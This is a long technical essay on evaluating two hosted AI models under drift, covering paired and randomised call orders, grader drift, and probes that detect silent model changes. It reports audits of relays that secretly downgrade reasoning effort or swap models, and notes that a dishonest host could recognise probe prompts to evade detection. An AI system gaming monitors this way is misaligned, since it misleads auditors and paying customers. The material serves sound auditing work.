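It was also unclear which unit the analysis should use. With the 48 blocks as the unit, the fixed layout gives an estimated standard error of 0.659%, and the apparent difference between two samples of the same wheat is significant at the 5% level. With the 96 pairs as the unit, the estimate is 0.897%, and the difference just misses significance. A fixed layout gives the experimenter no basis for choosing between these analyses. Randomising the layout resolves the ambiguity, because the unit of analysis is then the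 unit whose order was randomised.

This was one layout on one field, so it shows only that a fixed order can give a badly wrong result. Barbacki and Fisher also split the data into six smaller experiments, and "A" came out ahead in all six. But these shared the same field, so one pattern running along its length could have favored "A" in all of them.

In 1911, Student calculated that comparing adjacent plots needed less than two-thirds of the land that a random comparison needed for root crops, and less than half for wheat (Ziliak, 2011, in *Field Experiments in Economics*). These figures support pairing, but an experimenter can pair plots and still toss a coin to assign the treatments within each pair. The figures therefore don't favour balance over randomisation, although Ziliak, who writes as an advocate for Student, uses them to argue for it.

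Others also took Student's side. Ziliak quotes the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who conceded in 1935 that the half-drill strip's error estimate was "not quite correct" but asked which method's inaccuracy was numerically smaller. After Student died in 1937, *Note on some points in student's paper* (Neyman and Pearson, 1938) explained parts of a last paper he had meant to revise. Speed thinks Student was right that the gain in precision outweighed the theoretical flaw.

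Piepho, Malik and Williams (2026), in *An empirical comparison of systematic and randomized field experimental designs*, reach a conclusion closer to Fisher's. They assigned five imaginary treatments to plots in 120 overlapping sections of an old wheat uniformity trial and counted how often each design led to a false positive, a difference that wasn't there. The randomised designs kept false positives near the intended 5%. A systematic order that gave every treatment the same average position, as ABBA does, produced too many, while a simple repeating order, ABCDE, produced too few. Data from three other fields gave broadly similar results.

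Piepho and colleagues also tested a compromise, drawing the layout at random from the 993 layouts that gave every treatment the same average position. Its error estimates were valid, so an experimenter can require some balance without losing this benefit of randomisation. But on the wheat data it was no more precise than ordinary randomised blocks.

### A coin toss for each pair

For hosted models, the simplest compromise is to keep the pairs and toss a coin for each to decide which model goes first. If both models' scores jump by the same *h* points during a test of *N* slots, the resulting error is still at most 2*h*/*N*.

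Shuffling all the calls without pairing them gives up this protection. By chance, A may have more than its share of the early slots. If the jump comes halfway through, the lead that A has built up by then has a standard deviation of about √*N*/2 slots, which makes the typical error

(2/*N*) × (√*N*/2) × *h* = *h*/√*N*.

The following table applies both results to a 10-point jump in a test of 400 calls.

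| Slots | Calls per slot | Coin toss in each pair, largest error | Unrestricted shuffle, typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |
| 40 | 10 | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 8 | 50 | 2.5 points | 3.8 points |

With one call per slot, even the shuffle does little harm, because random error in the answers already gives the comparison a standard error of about 4.6 points at a 70% pass rate. Pairing matters much more with larger batches.

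Tossing a coin to order each pair also allows a significance test that doesn't require a model of the drift. If A and B are equally good on every question, exchanging the labels within a pair only reverses the sign of that pair's difference. The evaluator can therefore compare the observed average difference with the averages from every other possible set of coin tosses. With ten pairs, there are 1,024 possible sets. If A scores higher in all ten, only two sets give a difference at least that large in either direction, so *p* is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. The test remains valid under any drift that depends only on time, because the drift's effect on each call is the same whichever model the coin assigned to it.

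If independent coin tosses decide the order within each pair, one model may go first much more often than the other. In ten pairs, there is an 11% chance that one of the models goes first at least eight times. The statistician Leonard Savage asked Fisher a similar question about what to do if a random draw produced a suspiciously regular layout. Fisher thought he would draw again, and that ideally a theory would exclude such layouts beforehand.

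An evaluator can exclude the most lopsided orders by tossing the coin once per block to choose between ABBA and BAAB. Each model then goes first in exactly half of the pairs, and a steady drift cancels within each block. Barbacki and Fisher's randomised blocks worked this way and gave a standard error 23% smaller than a separate toss for each pair. On hosted models, the gain shrinks as the test is divided into more, shorter slots. If scores drift by 10 points over the test, separate tosses leave an error of about 0.6 points with eight slots and about 0.002 points with 400. Tossing once per block also halves the number of tosses, so a very short test has fewer possible orders and a coarser significance test.

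### Betting on the pairs

The auditing method SWAP has used coin-tossed pairs on hosted models, although it compares two settings of one model rather than two models. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) designed it in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* for people who buy access through a relay, a reseller that forwards requests to the model's provider. When a customer pays for high reasoning effort, the relay can quietly lower the setting to save money.

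The auditor sends the same problem twice, once at the effort level the customer paid for and once at a lower one. The auditor flips a coin to decide which request goes first, and gives each a random identifier so that the relay cannot answer from a cache. A program scores both answers. If the relay has downgraded the higher-effort request to the lower setting, both answers come from the same process, and each is equally likely to be the better one. If the relay runs the request at the level the customer paid for, the higher-effort answer should score better more often.

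Zhang and colleagues measure the evidence with an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes a fraction *f* of it on the expensive answer in every pair. A win multiplies the money by 1 + *f*, a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Since the best stake isn't known beforehand, the method averages over all stakes from 0 to 1. After *s* wins and *l* losses, the evidence is

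*E* = ∫₀¹ (1 + *f*)^*s* (1 − *f*)^*l* d*f*.

SWAP certifies the relay as soon as *E* reaches 20. In a fair game, the gambler's expected wealth never changes, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the result after every pair and stop at any time without raising the risk of a false certificate above 5%. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because each extra look is another chance of a false positive.

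Seven wins in a row give *E* = 31.9, which is enough. One loss raises the minimum from seven decided pairs to eleven. The expected number of pairs rises steeply as the two settings become harder to tell apart. With no ties, the study's approximation gives about 8 pairs if the expensive setting wins 90% of the time, 36 if it wins 70%, and about 150 if it wins 60%.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 27 models from 11 providers and could certify 20, at a cost of between 0.1 cents and $3.70 each. For six of the others, including GPT-6 Astra, the two settings performed too similarly on problems that a program could score. Auditing the seventh, Claude Fable 5.2, would have cost more than $10. The study's main reported minimum is 14 requests, or seven pairs, but it also lists six pairs for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six pairs doesn't fit the formula, because six straight wins give only 18.1.

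On a relay the researchers built, SWAP certified every honest service and 3.7% of the downgraded ones. Of their 89 audits on seven commercial relays, 69 ended in a certificate. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one relay scored 0.94 at the expensive setting and 0.06 at the cheap one. Another scored 0.07 and 0.05, as if neither request had received much reasoning. A third scored 1.00 and 0.93, which suggests it was running cheap requests at high effort and charging for the extra tokens.

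However, a missing certificate does not prove tampering, because the 5% guarantee covers only false certificates. On one relay, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.90 and 0.72, close to the 0.95 and 0.67 that the researchers had measured on an honest channel, but the audit ran out of pairs before it could issue a certificate.

The study also shows why the two requests should be sent close together. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gap in accuracy between the two settings was 0.26 on 24 October 2026, 0.10 on 10 and 11 November, and 0.07 on 26 November. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the provider's service. Some of it may be chance, because each date had only 28 to 50 pairs, giving each gap a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.10. Either way, an auditor who compared today's answers with last month's could mistake the change for cheating, whereas two requests sent together run under the same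 conditions.

The same bet works for comparing two models. A wins when it passes a question that B fails, and B wins in the reverse case. If the models have equal pass rates at every moment and the questions are a random sample, each model is equally likely to win. This holds even if a shared grader changes in the middle of a pair, because the coin flip gives each model the same chance of being graded after the change. SWAP uses a bet in one direction only. An evaluator who doesn't know which model is better can place one bet on each and stop when either bet reaches 40, which takes at least eight straight wins.

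### When one reading affects the next

Companies use the term "switchback" for an experiment that alternates a whole system between two versions. Its main danger is carryover, where an earlier version still affects readings taken after the switch. For example, a ride-hailing platform that sends every passenger the nearest free car may leave the remaining cars badly placed when the test of the next policy begins.

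Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, look for the minimax design, which has the smallest worst-case expected squared error. They assume only that outcomes stay within fixed limits and that carryover disappears after *m* periods. Under those assumptions, the experimenter should toss a fair coin to choose a version and keep that version until the next toss. The tosses are *m* periods apart, except that the first and last stretches are twice as long. For example, if carryover lasts two periods and the test has twelve, the experimenter tosses at the start of periods 1, 5, 7 and 9.

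More frequent coin tosses would leave too few stretches in which one version ran long enough for the other's influence to fade, and less frequent tosses would leave too few independent comparisons. The estimate uses a reading only if the same version had been running for the previous *m* periods, so it discards about half of the data from the middle of the test.

Without carryover, the minimax design randomises each period independently, with no pairing. Bojinov and colleagues reach this result by allowing outcomes to vary arbitrarily from one period to the next, whereas pairing helps when neighbouring readings face similar conditions, as two API calls a few seconds apart usually do. Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*, add a similar kind of balance to online shopping experiments. At each step they randomise which products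 get a new treatment, but they keep the share of treated products fixed and treat each product equally often. In simulations and on real shopping data, this gave more precise estimates than randomising without balance.

Carryover may also fade gradually instead of ending at a known time. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, show that when it fades exponentially, the error of an ordinary switchback shrinks only with the cube root of the test's length, *T*, so halving the error takes a test eight times as long instead of four times. They propose discarding the readings from a burn-in period just after each switch. With a well-chosen burn-in, the error shrinks in proportion to √(log *T*/*T*), nearly as fast as without carryover. If the old version's influence fades with a time constant of one minute, for example, a five-minute burn-in reduces it to less than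 1% of its original size.

Hu's later study randomizes the length of each run instead, drawing it from a distribution that makes a switch more likely once carryover has passed. Compared with tossing a coin for blocks of equal length, this reduces the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32% in long tests, which cuts the typical error by about 18%.

### Carryover between API calls

A and B are usually separate services, so a call to one has few ways to affect the other, mostly through something they share, such as an account, a gateway or a grader. The sizes below are calculated from assumed figures, not measured.

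Some gateways may cache complete answers and return them when they receive the same request again. This would not affect an evaluator who asks each question once per model, but one who asks each question five times could receive five copies of one answer. Treating those copies as independent would make the reported standard error too small by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. A random identifier in each request, as in SWAP, guards against this.

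If both models share one account's rate limit, the first call of a pair can use up the quota that the second one needs. Suppose 2% of second calls fail for this reason and the software marks them as wrong. At a 70% pass rate, a model that always goes second loses 1.4 points. With ABBA or balanced coin tosses, each model loses 0.7 points, so the difference between them is unaffected. Repeating the failed calls is better, and a short delay adds little error. If 10% of one model's calls come a minute late while scores drift by 1 point an hour, the error is less than 0.002 points.

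**Sticky routing** mainly adds noise. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 16% of requests misrouted, the routing error would rise from 0.23 to 0.33 points if each choice of server lasted for two calls.

Larger effects are possible when one run can affect the next. If a grader marks many answers in one conversation, an excellent answer from A may make it grade B's next answer more harshly. An agent may also leave files or database entries that help or hinder the next agent. Choosing the order by coin toss does not fully solve this, because the stronger model's answers still tend to come before the weaker model's. The evaluator should open a new grading conversation for each answer and reset the agent's workspace after each task.

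If a reset is impossible, the alternative is to use longer slots and discard the start of each as burn-in. Discarding the first five minutes of every 15-minute slot loses a third of the calls and raises the standard error by 22%.

If a coin toss sets the order within each pair, the evaluator can also check roughly for carryover by comparing scores from first and second calls. With 400 calls at a 70% pass rate, that comparison has a standard error of 4.6 points, so it would reveal only a large effect. The evaluator can also do a trial run with the same model as both A and B, the equivalent of Barbacki and Fisher's single-variety field, to check whether the whole procedure produces false differences.

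## What does the result mean if only one model changed?

If one of the models changes during the test, alternating the calls still gives a fair average of the difference between them, but that average may not match the difference between any two versions the providers served. Weighing rarely has this problem, because the balance's zero drifts but the weights keep their masses, so there is one fixed difference to find. Because hosted models can change, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of open-weight models on different hosts, defines a service by its provider, settings and time of measurement as well as the model's name.

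### Shared and one-sided changes

A change to the grader, the gateway or the agents' tool environment can shift both models' scores, but weights, system prompts and serving software are usually specific to one model.

Whether a change is shared or one-sided depends on what the evaluator is comparing. According to Anthropic, the April 2026 instruction for Claude Code to keep its responses short affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The change was shared if the evaluator was comparing two of those models inside Claude Code, but one-sided if they were comparing Claude Code with another company's coding agent.

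Even two settings of one model can change separately. Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between Gemini 3 Flash's low and high effort settings varied between dates. Most of the movement was at low effort, where accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, while at high effort it stayed between 0.89 and 0.97.

### Grading saved answers again

Grader drift is the easiest kind to remove. The evaluator saves every answer and, after the last one arrives, grades them all in one run with one version of the grader. The order in which the models wrote the answers then doesn't affect how the grader marks them.

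*QuantiBias* (2026), which tests whether compressing a model makes it endorse stereotypes more often, needed this remedy. The researchers had a Gemini grader re-mark 150 answers a day after it first marked them. Of the 75 answers it had originally labelled as endorsing a stereotype, 24 lost the label, and no answer gained it. When a Claude grader re-marked the same answers, it did not remove the label from any. The researchers' program for sending requests to Gemini had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens to each request, which probably caused the change.

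The researchers fixed the grading program's version and regraded the affected comparisons on one day. In the regraded results, an uncompressed Qwen model endorsed stereotypes in 8.5% of its answers and a lightly compressed version in 11.2%, a rise of 2.7 points. The uncompressed model's original figure was 12.5%, so comparing it with the new 11.2% would have shown a fall of 1.3 points. Grader drift alone was enough to reverse the sign of the difference, although the true direction is uncertain because the confidence intervals for 8.5% and 11.2% overlap.

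The evaluator doesn't need the original grader for this. In *OneDayAgent* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored an agent's March run at 80.39%. By July the researchers had lost access to that grader, so they regraded the saved run with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the score fell to 77.27%. Only the second score is comparable with their later runs.

The newest grader is not always the best choice. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable improvement between successive MiniMax releases used as graders. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave nearly all research proposals the same score, so marking everything with it would be consistent but nearly useless.

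Re-grading also can't fix problems that occurred while the models were writing. If a gateway cut off long prompts for an hour, the saved answers to those prompts are still based on incomplete text.

### When each model follows its own line

Let A's expected score start at *a* and rise by *r*_A points per slot, and let B's start at *b* and rise by *r*_B. In an ABBA block with slots numbered 0 to 3, both models' slots have an average time of 1.5. The measured difference is therefore

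(*a* − *b*) + 1.5(*r*_A − *r*_B),

which is the gap between the two lines in the middle of the block. Averaging over evenly spaced blocks gives the gap in the middle of the test.

A sequential run compares the models at different times. If A goes first, the result is A's level a quarter of the way through the test minus B's level three quarters of the way through. For example, if A improves steadily from 72 to 76 while B stays at 70, a sequential run gives A a lead of 3 points if A goes first and 5 if B does. ABBA gives 4 points, which is correct for the midpoint. All three results are below the 6-point lead that A has by the end.

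### A tie between models that were never equal

The problem is clearer with a jump. A's true level is 72 throughout. B's is 70 for the first 60% of the test, and then an update raises it to 75. A therefore leads by 2 points before the update and trails by 3 after it. If the evaluator alternates the calls, A's measured lead is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0.

The evaluator reports a tie, although the models were never equal. With 10,000 calls to each model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.3 to 1.3 points, which excludes the real differences both before and after the change.

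Changing the order only changes the mixture.

| Order | A's average | B's average | Measured lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating calls or many ABBA blocks | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Sequential run, A first | 72 | 74 | −2 |
| Sequential run, B first | 72 | 70 | 2 |

The last result is accurate for the old version of B but not for the one customers can call now, because the evaluator happened to finish testing B before the update.

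Fitting a common polynomial doesn't help either, because the method assumes that A − B is fixed, and here it has one value before B's gain and another after. B's 5-point gain is equivalent to a 2.5-point gain for both models, plus a further 2.5-point gain for B and a 2.5-point loss for A. The polynomial can absorb the shared gain but not the change in A − B. With alternating calls, the estimated difference stays close to zero whatever the polynomial's degree.

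### Choosing the target

The evaluator has to decide which difference the test should estimate, preferably before seeing the scores.

| Target | Lead of A in the example | Calls to use |
|---|---|---|
| A against the old version of B | 2 | the first 60% |
| A against the new version of B | −3 | the last 40% |
| Average over the test period | 0 | all |
| Difference now | −3 | the last 40%, or new calls |

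Researchers who publish results for others to check need to report a difference between named versions. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that if someone later fails to replicate a result reported under a model name that doesn't refer to a fixed version, nobody can tell whether the original claim was wrong, the methods differed or the system changed. An auditor who certifies a model also needs a named version and a way to know whether the provider still serves it.

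*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found that only 23.0% of medical trial articles reported the AI system's version as the reporting standard requires. According to the review, researchers ordinarily lock conventional medical AI for the length of a trial, but off-the-shelf generative systems keep changing.

In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Bing Zhang (2026) raised a similar objection to a meta-analysis of language models in mental health care. Zhang noted that the name "GPT-4" covered several snapshots, and that accuracy on one prime-number task had fallen from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. In *Authors' Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) answered that the treatments pooled in health research are rarely identical across studies, and that they had recorded model versions and dates where the original studies gave them. A pooled figure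 can reasonably summarise what studies of "GPT-4" found, but it is a poor prediction of how any one snapshot will perform, as is the tie in the example.

An average over the test period suits someone judging a service over time, such as a customer reviewing a month of a contract. The calls need to be spread evenly over the month, because a pooled result gives more weight to days with more calls. If A started 2 points ahead and B improved by 5 points halfway through the month, giving each day equal weight would put B ahead by 0.5 points. But if the evaluator made 90% of the calls before B improved, the pooled result would put A ahead by 1.5 points.

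A buyer choosing a model today needs the current difference, so calls from before the latest change no longer count. Using only the last 40% of the calls raises the standard error by 58%. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) tries to measure the current difference by running about 100 everyday tasks on leading models every day. In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to get worse within days, and OpenAI then announced that it had changed the model. In the second half of August, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 frequently swapped places in the top three, but one task is worth about one percentage point, so chance could explain many of those swaps.

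### Removing a separate trend from each model

An evaluator might try to correct for one-sided drift by fitting a separate line to each model's scores. In the example, A's line is flat and B's rises from 68.4 to 75.6 over the test. If the evaluator subtracts each trend to return both models to their starting levels, A appears to lead by 3.6 points. This correction removes B's real improvement as if it were measurement error, so it favours A even though a buyer should now choose B.

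Separate lines are more useful for describing the change than for removing it. B's estimated lead at the end of the test is 3.6 points, fairly close to the true 3. But the standard error at the end of a fitted line is twice that of a plain average of all the calls. If the evaluator can locate the jump, separate averages before and after it are more precise and avoid approximating a step with a straight line.

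### Shared changes with unequal effects

A change to a shared grader can also alter the measured difference between the models, and neither ABBA nor polynomial drift removal corrects this. Measuring instruments have an equivalent problem, which Swanson and Schlamminger call drift in sensitivity. It affects large readings more than small ones. Experimenters reduce its effect by calibrating repeatedly or by comparing objects of nearly equal mass.

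Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, uses a measure that plays the part of sensitivity for a pass-or-fail grader. It is called *J*, and it equals the share of good answers the grader passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. If the grader has the same error rates for both models, then

measured difference = *J* × true difference.

When *J* is 0.5, a true lead of 10 points appears as 5. If an update lowers *J* to 0.3, the same lead appears as 3. A positive *J* can shrink a difference but not reverse it, and two equally good models still appear equal.

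Some graders barely distinguish better answers from worse ones on their usual scale. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had AI models review conference submissions on a four-point scale, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of 24 papers a 2. On 40 papers with known decisions, their ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance. When Guo asked for each paper's percentile instead, GPT-6.1 Sol ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 66% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 72% of the time. An evaluator who re-grades saved answers can therefore sometimes recover sensitivity by asking for scores on a finer scale.

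A grader that penalises one model's style does more harm. The formula then has an extra term:

measured difference = *J* × true difference + δ,

where δ comes from the difference in the grader's error rates between the two models. It can be larger than the true difference and have the opposite sign.

This happened when Li had four AI graders assess customer-service conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark that also checks automatically whether the agent left the shop's database in the right state. By that check, GPT-4o was 9.0 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on retail tasks. Three graders also rated it worse, but GPT-6 Sol rated it 17.8 points better. GPT-6 Sol's *J* on these tasks was only 0.11, so the true gap lowered GPT-4o's relative rating by about 1 point, while δ raised it by nearly 19.

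The shop's policy told agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation and GPT-4o broke it much less often, but the database check didn't test for it. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in 31.7% of those rejections. It never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successes. If the rule was decisive wherever GPT-6 Sol cited it, it accounts for the whole gap between the two agents' rejection rates. Whether the grader was wrong depends on what it was meant to measure, since a shop that cares about its policy may want the stricter standard.

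If a gateway replaced one of these four graders with another during a test, ABBA would average their results. One grader put Claude 21.1 points ahead. If that grader scored half the test and GPT-6 Sol scored the other half, Claude would lead by less than 2 points, which matches neither grader's result. Successive versions of one grader probably differ less than these four, which came from three companies.

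Changes in grading often affect models unequally. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five graders compare the same saved answers from nine systems. The graders' rankings correlated with the human ranking at values from 0.17 to 0.89. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) marked twelve models' saved answers on Indian financial regulation by strict text matching and then with an AI grader. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under text matching, but the AI grader accepted 93.9% of the answers that text matching had failed.

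*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends converting the old scores if the grader's whole scale moved, regrading everything if it now ranks the work differently, and not using the new version if it no longer separates good work from bad. Converting scores can't account for a changed ranking, because two answers with the same old score may need different new ones.

Corrections based on one model's answers may not suit another's. Li corrected graders' verdicts on new versions of coding agents using error rates measured on the previous versions. This raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, partly because the correction divides δ by *J*, which was small. Having people or programs check a sample of both models' current answers is safer. In Li's simulations, checking 80 tasks for both versions gave a confidence interval about 15 points wide, narrow enough to detect a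 reversal like GPT-6 Sol's but not a bias of 2 points.

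## Can an evaluator find out when a model changed?

An evaluator can report a separate result for each version of a model only if they know when the version changed. Providers announce some changes, but the evaluator has to detect silent updates from the outside, and benchmark scores are a poor way to do that.

Suppose a model's pass rate is *p* and an update moves it by *h*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the move at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

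*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *h*²

independent answers on each side of the change. For a 5-point jump at a pass rate of 70%, that is about 1,300 answers before the change and 1,300 after it. Asking the same questions on both sides cuts this to about 750 if pass rates vary across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. Both figures assume that the evaluator already knows where to divide the data.

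Many changes are also much smaller than 5 points. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with quantized versions, which store the weights in less precise numbers and are cheaper to run. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge benchmark and its quantized version 77.8%. Running benchmarks continuously is also expensive. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a project called DailyBench monitored five APIs this way and stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

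A probe is a cheap, fixed request that the evaluator repeats throughout the test to see whether the answers change. The evaluator can track log probabilities this way, but many APIs don't return them.

### Nearly tied tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (ICML 2026) describes Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a probe that needs only the first token of the answer. A border input is a prompt for which two or more first tokens are nearly tied as the most likely.

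Such prompts are sensitive because of how temperature works. A model gives each possible next token a number called a logit. If the logits of two tokens differ by Δ and the temperature is *T*, the first token is e^(Δ/*T*) times as likely as the second. The table shows the effect of a tiny update that raises Δ by 0.05.

| Gap between the two logits | Leading token's share at *T* = 1 | Leading token's share at *T* = 0.01 |
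|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0.05 | 50%, then 51% | 50%, then 99% |
| 2, then 2.05 | 88%, then 89% | 100%, then 100% |

At a low temperature, the update changes the output from an even mix of answers to nearly always the same one, but only if the tokens were tied beforehand. The paper proves more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test grows without limit for a tied prompt and shrinks to zero for a prompt with one token that is clearly the most likely.

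Exact ties should almost never occur, but the researchers found many prompts that behave like ties. They attribute this to rounding and small variations between runs of the same computation.

To find border inputs, the researchers send many single-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then sample each border input 50 times as a reference. To check for a change later, they send five border inputs three times each and measure how far the mix of answers has moved from the reference.

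The five inputs are necessary because three answers to a single input can agree by chance. If two tokens are equally likely, this happens a quarter of the time. The chance that it happens on all five inputs is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

The researchers tested B3IT on nine small open models altered by known amounts. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5. With hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices, B3IT scored 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Log-probability tracking did slightly better than B3IT. B3IT scored 0.87 even when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

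The researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models, and found at least one border input on 73% of them after trying 1,000 prompts. Trying 2,000 prompts and allowing some models to reason first raised this to 78%. They chose endpoints partly for their low prices, so the figure may not hold for the most expensive models. In an earlier search, they found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API but none on Amazon Bedrock, and none for Gemini 3 Flash on either of Google's platforms. The method also fails if a model always reasons before answering and the API hides the reasoning, because the evaluator then can't see the first token.

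A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for another model, so the evaluator has to find border inputs separately for A, B and the grader.

The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change as lasting only if it persisted for at least four days, which is longer than many evaluations. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from log-probability tracking, although the two studies covered different endpoints. A public changelog directly confirmed one of the eight, in which the host Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

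### Comparing a model with a reference

B3IT can show that an endpoint has changed since the first check, but not which model it was serving then. Other tests check the model's identity by comparing the endpoint with a trusted source.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) established the approach of comparing an API's answers with those of a reference copy. The evaluator gives both the same prompts and counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. If both serve the same model, an API answer and a reference answer should match at about as many positions as two answers from the same source. Without a reference copy, the evaluator can compare the endpoint's new answers with its earlier ones to detect a change.

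A test that counts matches position by position can miss some differences. If one model answers AA or BB with equal probability and another answers AB or BA with equal probability, each position matches half the time whether the two answers come from the same model or different ones, so the test detects no difference. The test can also flag trivial differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), it flagged one host in every trial because the API dropped the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space cut the rate to 21%.

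Zhu and colleagues propose a different test for models whose weights anyone can download. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the API and 100 from a local copy, and ranks the API's answer among the 100 by how unusual its words are for the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test needs only one API call per prompt and can use ordinary prompts. It often detected 4-bit quantization, but it had almost no power to detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

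Both tests have trouble with honest hosts that use different settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how unlikely each answer is under a local copy of the model. It then adjusts the copy's temperature to fit the whole batch and counts the answers that are still extremely unlikely. The adjustment accounts for an unusual setting, which shifts the whole batch, but a substitute model still leaves a few odd answers.

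When a host replaced 10% of answers, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases, using 200 requests. False alarms stayed below 7% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints. When the researchers recalibrated the two older tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither detected the 10% substitution. The new method never detected more than 7% of substitutions when the substitute was the model's previous release, served from its developer's platform with default settings, even with a quarter of the answers replaced.

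Evaluators can't run a local copy of closed models such as Claude and GPT, so they have to get reference answers from the official API. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit sends five such prompts 50 times each and compares the choices with 5,000 stored reference answers. For the four models in the cost analysis, audits reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than 5 cents each.

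However, this audit detects changes in settings as well as changes of model. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Sol a new persona or told it to prefer certain options, the audit rejected it every time, although the model was the same. That is a false alarm for someone looking for a dishonest relay, but it is useful to an evaluator because a new system prompt can change benchmark scores too.

A stored reference can also become outdated. If the official provider updates its model, an honest relay will no longer match the old answers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 relays, avoided this by collecting new official answers in each round. When 35 combinations of relay and model were retested 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a warning flag. Some of these may have been borderline, but a relay that passes an audit before the test may not pass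 one during it.

### What probes can miss

A probe is weakest when a change affects only some requests. Suppose two tokens are equally likely on a border input, and a fault makes affected requests always return the first. If the fault affects 16% of requests, as Anthropic's misrouting did in its worst hour, the first token's share rises from 50% to

0.84 × 50% + 0.16 × 100% = 58%.

Detecting that rise with 80% power takes about 300 calls, even if the evaluator knows the original share exactly. At the earlier misrouting rate of 0.8%, the share rises only to 50.4%, and detecting the rise takes more than 120,000 calls. A fault that rare would also have little effect on the benchmark score.

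A more serious gap is that simple probes can miss faults that affect only certain requests. A one-token probe would never have revealed the bug in how GPT-6 Sol handled images, or the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour of inactivity. The probes should therefore include a few requests like those in the benchmark, with images, long documents or tool calls if the benchmark uses them.

A dishonest host may also recognise the probes. Cai and colleagues describe how a host could compare incoming prompts with known tests, answer any matches with the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one. Single-token prompts repeated every few minutes are easy to recognise. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user prompts for this reason, but they have not tested their method against a host that knows how it works. Miao and colleagues leave the problem to future work. The problem matters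 most with relays, which can profit from substitution.

Caching can look like a model change even when nobody is being dishonest. If a gateway stores the first answer to a border input and keeps returning it, the evaluator sees the same token every time. Adding a random identifier to the prompt would bypass the cache but would probably break the tie, so it is better to switch caching off. The evaluator also needs to control the temperature, but six of 36 endpoints in the *API-TAIL* study ignored that setting.

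### Splitting the data

No published trial has combined these probes with an ABBA comparison, so the following procedure extends the methods above. Before the test, the evaluator finds border inputs for A, B and the grader and records the usual mix of answers. During the test, the software checks all three endpoints at regular intervals, such as after every 20 pairs.

The evaluator also saves the time of each call, the model name in the response, any system fingerprint and the reported token counts. A new fingerprint is weak evidence on its own, since Ristea and Mavroudis found at least 37 fingerprints under every model name they tested. Token counts can be more informative, because if an identical probe suddenly uses more input tokens, someone may have added hidden instructions. But Wu and colleagues found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official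 API, and they could not tell whether the relays had added text or just counted differently.

If a check raises an alarm, the change probably happened between that check and the last normal one. The evaluator leaves out the pairs in that interval and calculates A − B separately for the pairs before and after it. In a test of 600 pairs, leaving out 20 raises the standard error by less than 2%. If only the grader changed, re-grading the saved answers is better than splitting the test.

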